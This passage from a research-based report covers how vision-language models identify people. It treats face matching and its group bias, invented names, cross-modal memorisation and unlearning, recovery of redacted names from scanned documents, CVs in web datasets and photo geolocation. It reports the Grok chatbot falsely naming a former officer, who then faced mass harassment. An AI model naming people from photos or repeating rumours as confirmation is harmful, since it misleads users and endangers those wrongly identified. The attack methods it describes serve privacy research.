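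Chat models are also slow at matching people. Scoring 10,000 comparisons from IJB-C took about 20 days per model on a high-end graphics processor, because each comparison involved so many pairs of images. A dedicated system processes each photo once and then compares only lists of numbers. For now, open chat models of this size are practical only for checking an existing shortlist.

### Errors by ethnicity and gender

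The yes-or-no benchmark and the scoring study both used RFW, which has 6,000 pairs for each of four groups. This table shows how often Qwen2-VL-7B was wrong in each.

| Group | Errors with yes-or-no answers | Equal error rate with scores |
|---|---|---|
| African | 39.6% | 39.6% |
| Asian | 34.5% | 24.4% |
| Caucasian | 23.3% | 34.6% |
| Indian | 31.7% | 34.1% |

In both studies, nearly every model made the most errors on African faces. The dedicated network's error rates ranged from 0.7% to 2.3% across the four groups. The chat models made more errors, and their error rates varied more between groups.

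The studies disagree about which group the models did best on. With yes-or-no answers it was Caucasian people, and with scores it was Asian people. Qwen2-VL-7B and the other four models in both studies all show this reversal. The methods differ, since the scoring study used a separate threshold for each group when calculating these rates. But for Qwen2-VL-7B, the two columns would nearly agree if the Asian and Caucasian figures in the second were swapped. The two labels were quite possibly mixed up in the scoring study, so its finding that models did best on Asian faces needs checking.

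On IJB-C, Caucasian people had the highest equal error rate for five of the eight models. Qwen2-VL-7B, for example, had an equal error rate of 9.1% for Caucasian people and 6.3% for African people. Öztürk and colleagues point out that face recognition usually shows the opposite pattern. The result might not be reliable, because most of the gaps were small and each of the other groups had only 670 to 800 comparisons.

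A real product would probably use the same threshold for everyone, which can make the differences much larger. At the threshold where FaceLLM-8B's overall false match and false non-match rates on RFW were equal, its false match rate was 47.8 percentage points higher for the worst-off group than for the best-off group, a factor of 4.76. This implies that it wrongly matched about 60% of pairs of different people in the worst-off group, compared with about 13% in the best-off group.

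Gender made less difference. Seven of the eight models had a higher equal error rate for women on IJB-C, the only one of the two datasets with gender labels, but the gap was at most 3.8 percentage points.

Similar error rates across groups aren't always a good sign. Ovis1.5 had the most even false match rates on RFW of any model, but its equal error rate was 49.2%, which is close to guessing for every group.

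### Why a model invents names

A chat model writes a name in pieces, choosing each one in light of the photo, the question and the pieces so far. If the pieces are t₁, t₂ and so on, then

P(name | photo, question) = P(t₁ | photo, question) × P(t₂ | t₁, photo, question) × …

A model can learn to associate a face with the right name only if something in its training data connects the two. If Clara Whitmore was never in that data, the model can still generate her name, but her face won't make it more likely than thousands of others.

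The model might infer her sex, rough age and likely background, and favour names common among similar people. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 500 women like her is called Clara and one in 20,000 has the surname Whitmore. If first names and surnames are independent, a model that guessed names at those rates would produce "Clara Whitmore" once in ten million attempts. In practice, a model that correctly names a stranger must have used one of the other three routes.

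A model will say it doesn't know only if its training has made that answer more likely than a plausible name. The wording of the request also matters. Webster and Furon asked for ten names for each person, at least nine of which had to be wrong, so their set-up would have produced many false names even if the models had recognised everybody. They could filter the names with CLIP, but an ordinary user has no such check and can't tell from a chat model's answer alone whether a name is invented.

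### When a wrong name spreads

In June 2026, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, wrongly named two people as officers in a police video from the south of England. The video showed police handcuffing Henry Nowak, an 18-year-old student, after an attacker fatally stabbed him. Full Fact's *Incorrect names for police officers involved in Henry Nowak arrest circulate online* reports that the local police federation, a staff association, confirmed that neither person was involved.

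A former police officer whom Grok falsely identified in the Henry Nowak arrest had left the force more than a year before it. In Full Fact's *It escalated to a quite horrendous point*, she describes how a few derogatory comments turned into an onslaught from thousands of people within four or five hours. Some wrote that she shouldn't be alive. The police moved her to a safe location, as Q Radio's *Ex police officer falsely identified by Grok in Henry Nowak arrest* also reports. Grok later acknowledged the error, but X didn't respond to Full Fact's request for comment.

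It isn't clear how Grok arrived at the names. Social media posts were spreading them with an old photo, apparently from articles about nominations for a bravery award. Grok may have tried to match faces in the video, but it seems more likely that it repeated those posts. If so, better face matching might not have prevented the mistake. The woman was particularly worried that people were using Grok to check facts, since its answer would have looked to them like independent confirmation of the rumour.

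The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, describes a second case, from January 2026, in which a fabricated face reportedly generated by Grok spread online with a false name. The name was supposed to be that of a US immigration agent involved in a shooting in Minneapolis, and some people took it to mean the publisher of a local newspaper. At least two uninvolved men allegedly suffered harassment and damage to their reputations. FOX21's *Minneapolis shooting prompts spread of misrepresented and fabricated images online* reports that nobody knows how the name became linked to the shooting, so there is no good evidence that Grok supplied it.

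## How does this differ from memorising text?

Language models sometimes repeat parts of their training data word for word. A vision-language model that names someone from a new photo also relies on its training data, but it produces a name or a fact for a photo that wasn't in that data, without copying anything. This makes the behaviour harder to detect and undo. The difference is smaller than it looks, because language models can also recall facts in answer to questions that weren't in their training data.

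### Reciting a passage

The usual test for memorised text gives a model the start of a training passage and checks whether it produces the rest. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026), a study of the open Pythia models, uses a common version in which the model receives the first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) and must reproduce the next 32 exactly, always choosing the most likely next token.

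*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that models recite more of their training data when they are larger, when a passage occurs more often in that data, and when the prompt is longer. All three relationships are log-linear, so going from ten copies of a passage to a hundred increases recitation about as much as going from one to ten. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026), a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model likewise recited less than a three-billion-parameter version trained under the same conditions.

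Exact matching can overstate or understate what a model has memorised. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that a capable model will copy text from its prompt whether or not it trained on that text, so testers also need to try comparable passages from outside the training data. A model can also have memorised a passage without reproducing it exactly. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a book passage that a model had no measurable chance of reproducing exactly, but an 86% chance of reproducing to within five small edits. The researchers' copy of the book contained a typo, which the model's closest version corrected.

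### Replacing the passage with a photo

The table compares reciting a passage with naming someone from a photo. The middle column is a text-only case that falls somewhere between them.

| | Reciting a passage | Answering a question about a named person | Naming a person from a new photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user supplies | The start of a training passage | A name and a question | A photo |
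| Does the input have to match the training data? | Yes, closely | No | No |
| What the model produces | A copy | A fact, in any wording | A name, or a fact about the person |
| Who can ask | Someone who has part of the text | Someone who knows the name | Anyone who has a photo of the person |
| Would a search for copied text find it? | Often | Rarely | Rarely |

A developer can block answers that copy a long stretch of training text, because a match of 50 words is rarely a coincidence. A name such as "Clara Whitmore" is too short for this test, and whether it does harm depends on the context. The name is harmless in an answer about her school's prize-giving, but it identifies a stranger in an answer about a holiday photo. A filter that compares the answer with the training text can't tell these cases apart.

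Developers can reduce recitation of text by removing duplicate passages from the training data, but 75 photos of one person may all be different pictures, so removing duplicates would leave them all in place. The same face would still be paired repeatedly with the same name, and that repetition was enough for Hintersdorf and colleagues' test to detect nearly everyone they had added with 75 photos each.

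### Recognising, then recalling

"Where did Clara Whitmore go to university?" is a question with one step, since the model only has to recall the fact. "Where did this woman go to university?", asked about a photo, has two. The model must first work out who she is. Leaving lucky guesses aside,

P(right answer | photo) = P(recognises her) × P(recalls the fact | recognises her)

Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues measured the two steps separately in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (2024). They built a set of 15,395 well-known subjects with a photo of each. About 64% were celebrities, and the rest were landmarks, paintings and brand logos. They asked each model to name the subject of every photo. For the subjects it named correctly, they then asked factual questions, once with the name and once with the photo.

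| Model | Subjects recognised | Right answers when given the name | Right answers when given the photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 925 | 45.3% | 27.6% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 1,286 | 65.6% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 3,143 | 47.6% | 43.3% |

Even when a model recognised someone from a photo, it often failed to recall a fact that it could give when asked about the person by name. Failure to recognise people was the bigger obstacle, though. Qwen2-VL recognised about 20% of the subjects and, from their photos, answered 43.3% of the questions about those people, or roughly 9% of the questions for the whole set. The equivalent figure for LLaVA-1.5-7B was under 2%. The models' results aren't directly comparable, because each model answered questions about a different set of subjects.

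Cohen and colleagues think the models spend too much of their processing on the first step, identifying the person. The language model inside LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers. The researchers showed it a photo of one subject and, at a chosen layer, swapped in the internal image data from a photo of another. When they did this in an early layer, the model named the second subject. After about layer 20 the swap no longer had this effect, so by then the identity had passed from the image data to the part of the network that forms the answer. That leaves about 12 layers to look up a fact. The models' mistakes fit this explanation. When asked to name someone's spouse, they often gave the person's own name.

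Not all vision-language models have this weakness. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) compared 14 of them with the language models they were made from, and 11 were worse at recalling facts from images. In the better models that the study examined closely, recognition finished early enough for the model to use the same recall mechanism it uses for text. In any case, the gap gives people little protection, because once a model has written a name, it can recall the associated facts as it would for any text question.

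Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can know a fact about the subject of a photo but fail to give it because they misidentify the subject. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested four open reasoning models, the largest with 30 billion parameters, on 1,257 questions about the subjects of photos. On average, 76.3% of the errors came from mistaking the subject for someone or something else. When the researchers replaced the photo with the subject's name, the models answered 84.9% of those questions correctly, which eliminated nearly two-thirds of all the errors.

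Min and colleagues also tested what helps a model recognise a subject by taking reasoning that had ended in a wrong answer and inserting a sentence just before the model's first wrong guess. A sentence about a distinctive detail, such as the keys that traditionally mark a figure in a painting as Saint Peter, raised the share of right answers by 13.3 percentage points, while a general description of the image raised it by 2.1. The details were strong hints, because the researchers kept only those from which another model could name the subject without seeing the picture. Still, the experiment suggests that an object in the photo, rather than the face, may lead a model to a name it learned in training. In such cases, it is hard to separate stored association from contextual inference.

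The researchers then trained the models to look for such details, without using images of the test subjects. After this training, Qwen3.5-9B recognised 794 of 2,264 test images in all eight attempts, up from 693. It had presumably learned to identify these subjects before this training but hadn't named them reliably. Testing a model with a single question can therefore underestimate what it has learned.

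### A hundred invented people

It is hard to know whether a model learned a fact about a real person from text, images or both. In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by inventing 100 people. Each had a made-up name, a three-digit "favourite number" and a fixed combination of characteristics such as age range, hairstyle, clothing and background. For each person, an image generator produced 100 training pictures, and a chat model wrote 100 training descriptions in the style of someone describing a friend. The researchers kept one more picture and description of each person for testing.

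The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3, an open chat model from Google, to give the right name. They trained one version only on descriptions and another only on pictures, then tested both on naming people from new descriptions and new pictures.

| Trained on | Named from a new description | Named from a new picture |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 100% | 35–36% |
| Pictures | 62–68% | 100% |

The ranges cover three versions of each model, which also learned the favourite numbers in different ways. Guessing would give about 1%, so some of what the models learned in one form clearly carried over to the other, but much of it did not. The knowledge carried over nearly twice as well from pictures to descriptions as from descriptions to pictures.

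Showing the model a different picture or description in each pass over the data, instead of repeating the same one, made it more accurate on both forms but didn't close the gap between them. Models that saw the same picture repeatedly started to get worse after about 25 passes. Increasing the model's size didn't close the gap either. Wen and colleagues compared versions of Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and the larger ones were better at both tasks. But at a given level of accuracy on the form they had trained on, they did about as well on the other form as the smallest model. Telling the model to think back to what it had learned from the other form made no real difference. Extra training on matched pictures and captions of similar invented people did help, though training on ordinary captioned photos didn't.

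The favourite numbers represented private facts. In one version, the model learned names from pictures and, separately, numbers from names. It never saw a picture together with a number, yet it gave the right number for 65% of the new pictures. Combining the two steps perfectly would have given 99%. The equivalent model trained on descriptions got only 11% right from new descriptions. With a real person, a staff page might show their portrait and name, while a sports club's website gives the same name and a home town. A model trained on both pages might get from the face to the home town, although neither page contains both.

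In a further experiment, the researchers printed each person's number on the training pictures, although it was irrelevant to the task of naming the person. The model almost never gave the number when asked for it. But it had learned something about the numbers. After 100 training passes, it did better at naming a person when the picture showed that person's own number than when it showed someone else's in about 70% of comparisons (chance would be 50%). The next section covers how readily models reveal details from documents they trained on, which is a separate question.

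These experiments show more about how knowledge moves between text and images than about how models recognise faces. The example prompt in the paper specifies hair, clothing, an accessory and a background, but nothing that would keep the face the same across pictures. The model could score well by associating a name with a pink shirt, glasses and mountains, all of which a written description also lists. Real people change their clothes, and few descriptions capture a face well enough to pick it out. A model that had only read about Clara Whitmore would probably do much worse than 35% at naming her from a photo.

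### What remains after unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain data. Wen and colleagues tried a simple form of it by training the models further with the wrong name attached to each person.

When a model unlearned names using the form in which it had first learned them, it became worse at naming people from both pictures and descriptions, to a similar degree. Unlearning with the other form had an uneven effect. A model that had learned names from pictures and then unlearned them from descriptions could no longer name people well from descriptions, but it still named most of them from pictures.

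Work with real subjects suggests the same. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, tried to make open chat models forget facts about 250 people, landmarks, films and other subjects that the models recognised both by name and from a photo. They compared four unlearning methods. The table shows the share of questions that Qwen3-VL-8B still answered correctly after the most forceful one.

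| Type of question | Before | After unlearning from text | After unlearning from images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject named in text | 85.1% | 49.8% | 62.9% |
| The same, reworded | 82.0% | 55.6% | 66.3% |
| Subject shown in a photo | 82.6% | 71.0% | 45.2% |
| Other subjects, named in text | 82.3% | 67.4% | 69.8% |

After unlearning from text, accuracy fell by 35 points on questions that named the subject but by less than 12 on questions that showed a photo. One version of the model replied that it didn't know where Taylor Swift was born when the question named her, but then gave the town when shown a picture of her. With the three other methods, the model still answered 72.6% to 79.6% of the photo questions correctly after unlearning from text.

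This matters because people who ask a company to delete their data will usually identify themselves by name. A developer who uses text to make a model unlearn that data, then tests it with text questions, would greatly overestimate how well the method worked. The method in the table also lowered the model's score on questions about other subjects by about 15 points, so applying it more forcefully would lower that score further.

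Unlearning from images carried over to text better than the reverse, but this isn't a general rule. In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in an older model when they removed harmful content instead of facts about particular subjects. Some methods work on images and text at once. The one in *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) cut the share of correct answers about the people to be forgotten from 39.2% to 4.8% with images and from 49.6% to 9.6% with text.

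### Measuring memorisation without a recitation

CLIP and similar models don't generate text, so a tester can't ask them to continue a passage. A good match between a photo and its caption is weak evidence of memorisation, because a model will match a photo of a dog on a beach with "a dog on a beach" even if it has never seen such a photo. The tester needs to know how much of the match comes from training on that particular pair.

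*Déjà vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models* (Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri, 2024) tests for memorisation by comparing two models. Captions usually leave out most of what is in a photo, so the test checks whether a model's response to the caption contains details that only the photo could have supplied.

1. The tester trains a target model and a reference model in the same way, on two sets of image-text pairs that don't overlap.
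2. The tester takes a caption from the target model's training set. It might read "stalls at a school fair", for a photo that also shows a tuba.
3. Each model picks the images that best fit the caption from a third, public collection.
4. An object detector lists what is in those images, and the tester works out what share of the objects in the original photo they contain.
5. If the target model's images contain more of those objects than the reference model's do, the extra share counts as memorisation.

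In this example, both models would find pictures with stalls, because stalls are common at school fairs. Only the target model would be expected to favour pictures with a tuba.

To score a whole model, the researchers take the share of training pairs for which the target model recovers more objects and subtract the share for which the reference model does. Without memorisation, the score would be close to zero. For models trained on 10 million pairs, it was 9.2%. The score fell as the training set grew from one million pairs to 50 million, but memorisation varied widely between pairs. Among the ten most affected pairs, the target recovered over 30 percentage points more of the objects than the reference.

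The test is of limited use for studying identity because it counts objects, and nobody has adapted it to names. It also requires a second model and full knowledge of the training data, which rules it out for most commercial products. Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues later found ways to estimate the same quantity for existing models without retraining. Open models typically scored lower than similar models trained on only part of the data, so small experiments may overstate average memorisation in released models.

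Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Captured by Captions*, object that the déjà vu test depends on the quality of the object detector and on having suitable public images. Their alternative, CLIPMem, uses the model's embeddings directly. For a model f, they define how well an image fits its own caption compared with unrelated ones:

alignment(f) = sim(image, caption) − average sim(image, other captions) − average sim(other images, caption)

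where sim is cosine similarity. If g is a model trained on the same data without that pair, then

CLIPMem = alignment(f) − alignment(g)

An easy pair scores high on both models, so the difference between its scores is small. Training a new g for every pair would take too long, so the researchers set aside 5,000 pairs at once.

The pairs that the model memorised most had wrong or imprecise captions. When the researchers shuffled the captions of 500 of the 5,000 pairs, those 500 scored 0.586 on average, compared with 0.440 for the others. This makes sense, because the model can't work out a wrong caption from the image and has to learn it by rote. Model size had a small effect, with a larger model averaging 0.457 and a smaller one 0.438. Wang and colleagues also conclude that the text encoder memorises more than the image encoder, but the paper gives a score of 0.209 to the text encoder in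 one place and to the image encoder in another, so it is unclear how reliable this finding is.

Their study doesn't cover names, but a model can't work out a person's name from the image, just as it can't work out a wrong caption. Captions with names may therefore be among those that models memorise most.

### Is it a difference of kind?

The comparison with a reference model came from research on text. *TRAP* (2026) describes the standard version, called counterfactual memorisation. For a passage x,

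memorisation of x = average likelihood of x for models trained with x − average likelihood for models trained without x

CLIPMem uses the fit between an image and its caption, where measures of text memorisation use the likelihood of a passage. In both cases, a model has memorised an item to the extent that training on it changed that value.

Most of the contrasts in the first table also disappear when identifying people in photos is compared with answering questions rather than reciting passages. Someone who asks a language model where a politician was born may use words that are not in the training data, and the model may answer in new words too. A search for copied text would miss this as easily as it misses a name under a photo. Wen and colleagues' model named people from new written descriptions every time, so the user of a text-only system doesn't need to know the name either.

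*Position* (2025) argues that researchers have overstated the privacy threat from word-for-word recitation, particularly for text that appeared fewer than four times in training. If so, tests for copied passages are a poor guide to privacy in language models as well as vision-language models, and it is better to compare the two by whether they can recall a fact when the question is reworded.

A photo is even further from the training text than a reworded question is. After unlearning from text, the model in the table kept 59% of its original accuracy on the original questions, 68% on reworded ones and 86% on questions with photos. That looks like a difference of degree, though a large one. The practical difference is more important. Someone would usually have to know a lot about a stranger already to describe them in words well enough for a model to name them, but would only have to be in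 the same place to take a photo.

Contextual inference, however, does not involve memorising the person. A model that had never trained on Clara Whitmore could read the school's name on her bag just as well, so a comparison with a reference model would show no difference.

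## Can models reveal people from scanned documents?

Models can reveal people from scanned documents in two ways. A model that can read will give a name that appears on a badge or an envelope. A model trained on a document can sometimes supply a name even after someone has removed it from the page. Researchers have shown this second kind of leak mainly in specialised models from 2022 and 2023, which at their normal settings recovered at most about 2% of the answers tested.

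### Questions about a page

In document question answering, a model receives an image of a page, such as a letter, form or invoice, and answers a question about it. Some systems first convert the image to text with optical character recognition (OCR), and others read the image directly. Developers usually fine-tune a general model on pages paired with questions and correct answers.

The risk comes from the answers used in training. If a question asks for the customer's name on an invoice, training pushes the model to produce that name when it sees the page. The developer wants the model to learn to read the name from the page, but memorizing it would reduce the training loss just as well.

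### Covering up the answer

Pinto, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Training Data from Document-Based VQA Models*, tested whether models can reveal information from scanned documents they were trained on. They used DocVQA, a public dataset of scanned industry documents with about 40,000 training examples, in which the answer always appears on the page. They fine-tuned three kinds of model that read images directly: Donut, Pix2Struct (in two sizes) and PaLI-3, a Google model with five billion parameters. They then covered every occurrence of the answer on pages from the training set with white boxes and asked the original question again.

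The software that located the answers sometimes missed one, so the researchers checked about 5,400 cases by hand. They removed those where the answer was still visible or easy to work out from the rest of the page, which left 4,654.

A correct reply could still be a guess, so they also trained a twin of each model without any of the test examples. If E is the set of covered answers that the original model gives correctly, and G is the set that the twin gives correctly, the memorised answers are

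M = E − G

that is, everything in E that is not also in G.

Suppose the training data includes an invoice from Pembury Joinery to Clara Whitmore, with £280.00 for labour and £132.60 for materials. All the details and replies here are invented.

| Question | Covered answer | Model trained on the invoice | Twin | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | Clara Whitmore | Clara Whitmore | Pembury Joinery | Memorised |
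| What is the page number? | 1 | 1 | 1 | Guessable |
| What is the invoice number? | 20817 | 280.00 | 132.60 | Not recovered |

The total of £412.60 would not be in the test, because anyone can add up the two items. The first row is a case of re-identification, since someone with only a redacted copy of the invoice would learn whose it was.

### How much the models recovered

At its highest image resolution, Donut gave 63 memorised answers out of 4,654, or 1.4%. Pix2Struct gave about 94, or 2%. PaLI-3's twin could also recover most of what PaLI-3 recovered at high resolution. None of the memorised answers was a personal detail.

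The personal details that Donut and Pix2Struct revealed were mostly people's names, travel destinations, and serial numbers of tickets or products. Not all of them would identify someone, because Pinto and colleagues define personal details broadly enough to include dates and web addresses. Some appeared only once in the training set, so removing duplicates would not have prevented them from leaking. However, fine-tuning normally makes several passes over a dataset, so even a unique example is used repeatedly.

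Comparing just two models is a rough test, because chance differences in training could make one succeed where the other fails. The researchers therefore trained 50 versions each of Donut and the smaller Pix2Struct, including each test example in the training data for 25 versions and leaving it out for the other 25. They then calculated each example's counterfactual memorisation, the measure described earlier for text, by comparing how often the two groups recovered the covered answer. Scores for the answers in M ranged from 0 to 1, so models recovered some answers only in some training runs. But models that hadn't trained on an example could rarely supply its answer, which supports the simpler two-model comparison.

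As Pinto and colleagues lowered the image resolution, Donut's count rose from 63 to 109, 168 and finally 756, or 16% of the test. They suggest that a model has to memorise the answers if it can't make out the words during training.

A later experiment at OpenAI supports this explanation. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) planted invented secrets, such as four-digit codes, in the fine-tuning data of language and vision-language models. When the model could read the code in its input, as it could with a sharp scan, it learned to copy the code and barely memorised it, even after many repetitions. When the code was missing from the input but present in the required answer, as it would be with an illegible scan, a few repetitions could be enough for the model to memorise it.

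In the same study, codes that appeared twice showed signs of memorisation when other codes in the data appeared up to 64 times, but none when every code appeared twice. Whether a model memorises the name on an invoice may therefore depend on the other documents in its training data, not only on how often that name appears.

### What an attacker would need

The main test assumes that the attacker has the original page with only the answer missing and knows the exact training question. This describes someone with a redacted copy quite well, but not someone who only knows that the document exists. Pinto and colleagues also tested the models with less information.

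| What the model received | Memorised answers from Donut | From Pix2Struct |
|---|---|---|
| The page without the answer, and the original question | 63 | about 94 |
| The page without any text, and the original question | 26 | 27 |
| An unrelated page, and the original question | 4 | 21 |

The second row resembles an attack by someone who has a blank copy of a standard form. Most of the personal details the models still revealed appeared more than six times in the training data. The few answers in the last row included some names and dates that appeared only once or twice, so a question alone can occasionally be enough. When given the right page but an unrelated question, the models revealed nothing.

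Rewording the question reduced leakage more than brightening, rotating or shifting the page did, though several unique personal details still leaked. An attacker can guess the wording of "Who is the customer?" fairly easily, so this sensitivity to wording offers limited protection.

Invoices can also reveal who sent them. Tito, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-Aware Document Visual Question Answering*, fine-tuned a model on real invoices, then tested it on new ones from which they had removed every clue to the sender's name that they could find. The model named 3.55% of senders whose other invoices were in its training data, compared with 0.17% of senders whose invoices were not. Before fine-tuning, it named none. The model had never seen these particular invoices, so it must have relied on something like their layout or wording, which is closer to recognising a face than to completing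 a redacted page. The senders were mostly organisations, but naming the sender of a self-employed plumber's invoice would identify a person.

### Teaching a model to say the answer is missing

Pinto and colleagues' countermeasure, called extraction blocking, adds a copy of each training example with the answer covered up and "ANSWER NOT PRESENT" as the correct reply. It cut the number of memorised answers to two for Donut and zero for the other models. The models' scores on ordinary questions also rose by 1.2 to 3.4 points on a 100-point scale. The alternatives, rewording each question or adding random characters to it, left Donut with 26 to 38 memorised answers and lowered its score by 3.1 to 12.5 points.

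Extraction blocking also worked against most of the altered pages and questions, which the models hadn't seen in training. The paper reports that the method reduced leaks of personal details to zero, but its results include one from Donut when the page was brighter than the original. The method has no formal guarantee, and Pinto and colleagues note that if a model gives the stock reply more readily for pages it trained on, the reply could reveal that a document was in the training data.

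### Few tests of newer models

Little follow-up work has examined current models. In *Reconstructing training data from document understanding models*, Dentan, Paran and Shabou (2024) attacked two older OCR-based models, LayoutLM and BROS, and reconstructed up to 4.1% of missing fields exactly, including names and invoice amounts. Using a membership test to select the most plausible reconstructions raised the accuracy to 22.5%. But the attacker needed full access to the model and had to know the length of the missing text.

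Other studies test only whether a document was in the training data. In *DocMIA*, Nguyen, Kerkouche and colleagues (2025) also attacked Donut and Pix2Struct, among other models. Their attacks with full access to the models identified at most about 11% of the training documents at a false-positive rate of 3%. *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference* (2026) uses a newer open model, Idefics2, but also tests membership rather than trying to recover names.

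*Beyond Visual Evidence* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the closest successor to Pinto and colleagues' work, tested three models that extract fields such as surname and document number from identity documents. Given images without any text, the models sometimes still produced two or more details belonging to the same person in the training data. A surname with its matching document number is more useful to a fraudster than either alone.

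Pinto and colleagues got nothing from plain blank images, but their test measured something different. They counted only the answer to a particular question, while Xu and colleagues counted matching details from anyone in the training data. An attacker using Xu and colleagues' approach would get somebody's details but couldn't choose whose. Xu and colleagues' unlearning method reduced this leakage by 4.8 percentage points more than the best existing method. None of these studies shows how often a leading commercial model would reveal a document it had trained on.

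### Names in plain view

Today's models can identify someone in a scanned document much more easily by reading the name on the page than by recovering it from training data. A simple way to distinguish the two is to cover the name. If the model can no longer identify the person, it was probably reading the name from the page.

After reading a name in a picture, a model still has to connect it with the right person. A badge usually belongs to whoever is wearing it. An envelope addressed to Clara Whitmore on a café table suggests that she is the woman sitting there, but it could belong to the woman's friend. An identity card is stronger evidence because the model can compare its portrait with the face in the photo. *MultiPriv* tests both steps by having models read names, addresses and card numbers from images and match a separate photo of a face to one of several named records.

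The measures that reduce memorisation don't help here. Extraction blocking teaches a model to decline when the answer is missing, but a badge shows the answer. The developer would have to make the model refuse to read some visible text, and models do this unevenly. *REVAL* (2025), a benchmark of vision-language models, found that Phi-3-Vision, a small Microsoft model, refused about 90% of requests for private information from military and government documents but refused requests for home addresses much less often.

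### CVs and passports in web data

The documents in these experiments came from datasets built for document processing, but personal documents also end up in the general image-text data used to train models like CLIP. DataComp CommonPool, whose face blurring came up earlier, was built from snapshots of the web archive Common Crawl taken between 2014 and 2022. Its developers extracted each image's address and alt text, the description that websites attach for people who can't see the picture. If someone had posted a scan of their CV where Common Crawl could reach it, the scan could enter the dataset with its alt text as the caption.

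Hong and colleagues looked for such documents in the same random 0.1% sample of CommonPool that they used to check the face blurring. They ran OCR on the images, searched the text and captions for keywords, and used Microsoft's Presidio software to flag likely personal information. Presidio made many mistakes, so they inspected the flagged images themselves. They found credit cards with names and security codes, driving licences, passports, birth certificates and US social security numbers, but didn't estimate how many of these the full dataset contains.

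For CVs and cover letters they did make an estimate:

1. A keyword search returned 3,770 samples, of which 3,634 images downloaded successfully.
2. Of these, 805 showed a legible document that wasn't obviously fake.
3. For 168 of them, the researchers found a matching person online, usually on LinkedIn, with at least three details in common, such as job title, city and graduation year.

Multiplying 168 by 1,000 gives an estimate of 168,000 real people's CVs in the whole dataset, with a 95% confidence interval of 136,000 to 200,000. The paper's figure of "at least 136,000" is the bottom of that range. The true number is probably higher, because the search missed some documents and the third step excluded people without a public profile. Scaling up the 805 instead would give about 800,000, though some of those may be convincing sample CVs.

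Of the 168 documents, 112 included a physical address, and 11 of those explicitly listed it as a home address. Some included a date of birth, a passport or driving licence number, or details of other people, such as referees and children. About 80% came from three image hosts (Bing, Pinterest and SlideShare), so the person described may not have uploaded the copy that the dataset links to.

Taking a document down later gives only partial protection. CommonPool is a list of links and captions, and 21.4% of the links in the sample had stopped working by April 2025. But the captions remained, and anyone who had downloaded the images earlier could have kept them. When someone found their medical records in LAION-5B, a similar dataset, and wanted them removed, one of its developers replied that the hosting website was responsible.

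Hong and colleagues audited the data, not the models trained on it. A model is probably less likely to reveal personal details from a CV in CommonPool than from an invoice in DocVQA. Document models train on questions that ask for such details, whereas a caption such as "Clara Whitmore CV" doesn't contain her phone number, so training on it does little to make a CLIP-style model learn the number. The greater risk is probably the portrait in some CVs, since the caption may pair it with a name.

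## What can a photo reveal without a recognisable face?

A photo that shows no face and no name can still reveal where someone was. In tests from late 2026, general-purpose models placed about a quarter of varied, everyday photos within a kilometre of where they were taken. Models can also guess facts such as someone's age or occupation from a picture of their room. Naming the person takes further steps, which often fail.

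### How a model locates a photo

Zhang and Cheng (2025), in *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models*, studied how Google's reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro locates street scenes. The model first lists visible clues such as text, buildings and plants, then compares them with general knowledge about the world to form a hypothesis and narrow it. In one picture, the words on two signs suggested Indonesia or Malaysia. The place name "Gambir", a railway company's mark and a distant monument then pointed to Gambir station in Jakarta.

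Different clues help locate a photo at different scales. *Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examines the reasoning Gemini 3 Flash wrote when it located photos successfully. The model cited signs in 69.2% of the photos it placed within 1 km, and small street fixtures nearly as often. When it got only the region right, it relied mostly on the type of landscape, the plants and the climate. In one example, it identified a shopping district in Austin, Texas, from the combination of three chain stores, although none of their signs gave an address.

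A model's written reasoning doesn't always show what determined its answer, so it is better to remove a clue from the photo and see whether the answer changes. In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) covered up a steel cross in a photo of a church in Suzhou, China. OpenAI's o3 had named the church from the original photo but could name only the city from the edited one. In *AI Knows Where You Are*, Wang, Shao and Kim (2025) hid the text in 120 photos of Korean shopping and leisure areas, and nearly every model became much less accurate.

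Text isn't always essential, though. Jin, Li and Sun's *VeilLens* study blurred the text in 500 dashcam photos of European cities, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview still placed 37.6% of them within half a kilometre, down from 40.2%. The drop may be small partly because the blurring software missed some signs, but signs are probably also less useful for locating ordinary roads than shopping streets.

A model's guesses about where a photo was taken tend to be either very close or far off. Zhang and Cheng found that Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 49% of their street scenes within 1 km, yet its average error was 141 km. They suggest that a single strong clue, such as a station name, can be enough to identify the location. Without one, the model has to choose between distant possibilities. "Spanish colonial" buildings might suggest Mexico City, Lima or Madrid, but not a random spot 200 km from Mexico City. The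 average error is therefore a poor measure of the risk from any one photo.

### DoxBench

Landmark photos and street panoramas poorly represent what people post online, so Luo and colleagues built DoxBench, a set of 500 photos they took with iPhones in six parts of California in 2025. They posed for many of the photos and sorted the set into three levels of privacy risk.

| Level | Shows a home or its immediate surroundings? | Has an identifiable person as its subject? | What the location reveals |
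|---|---|---|---|
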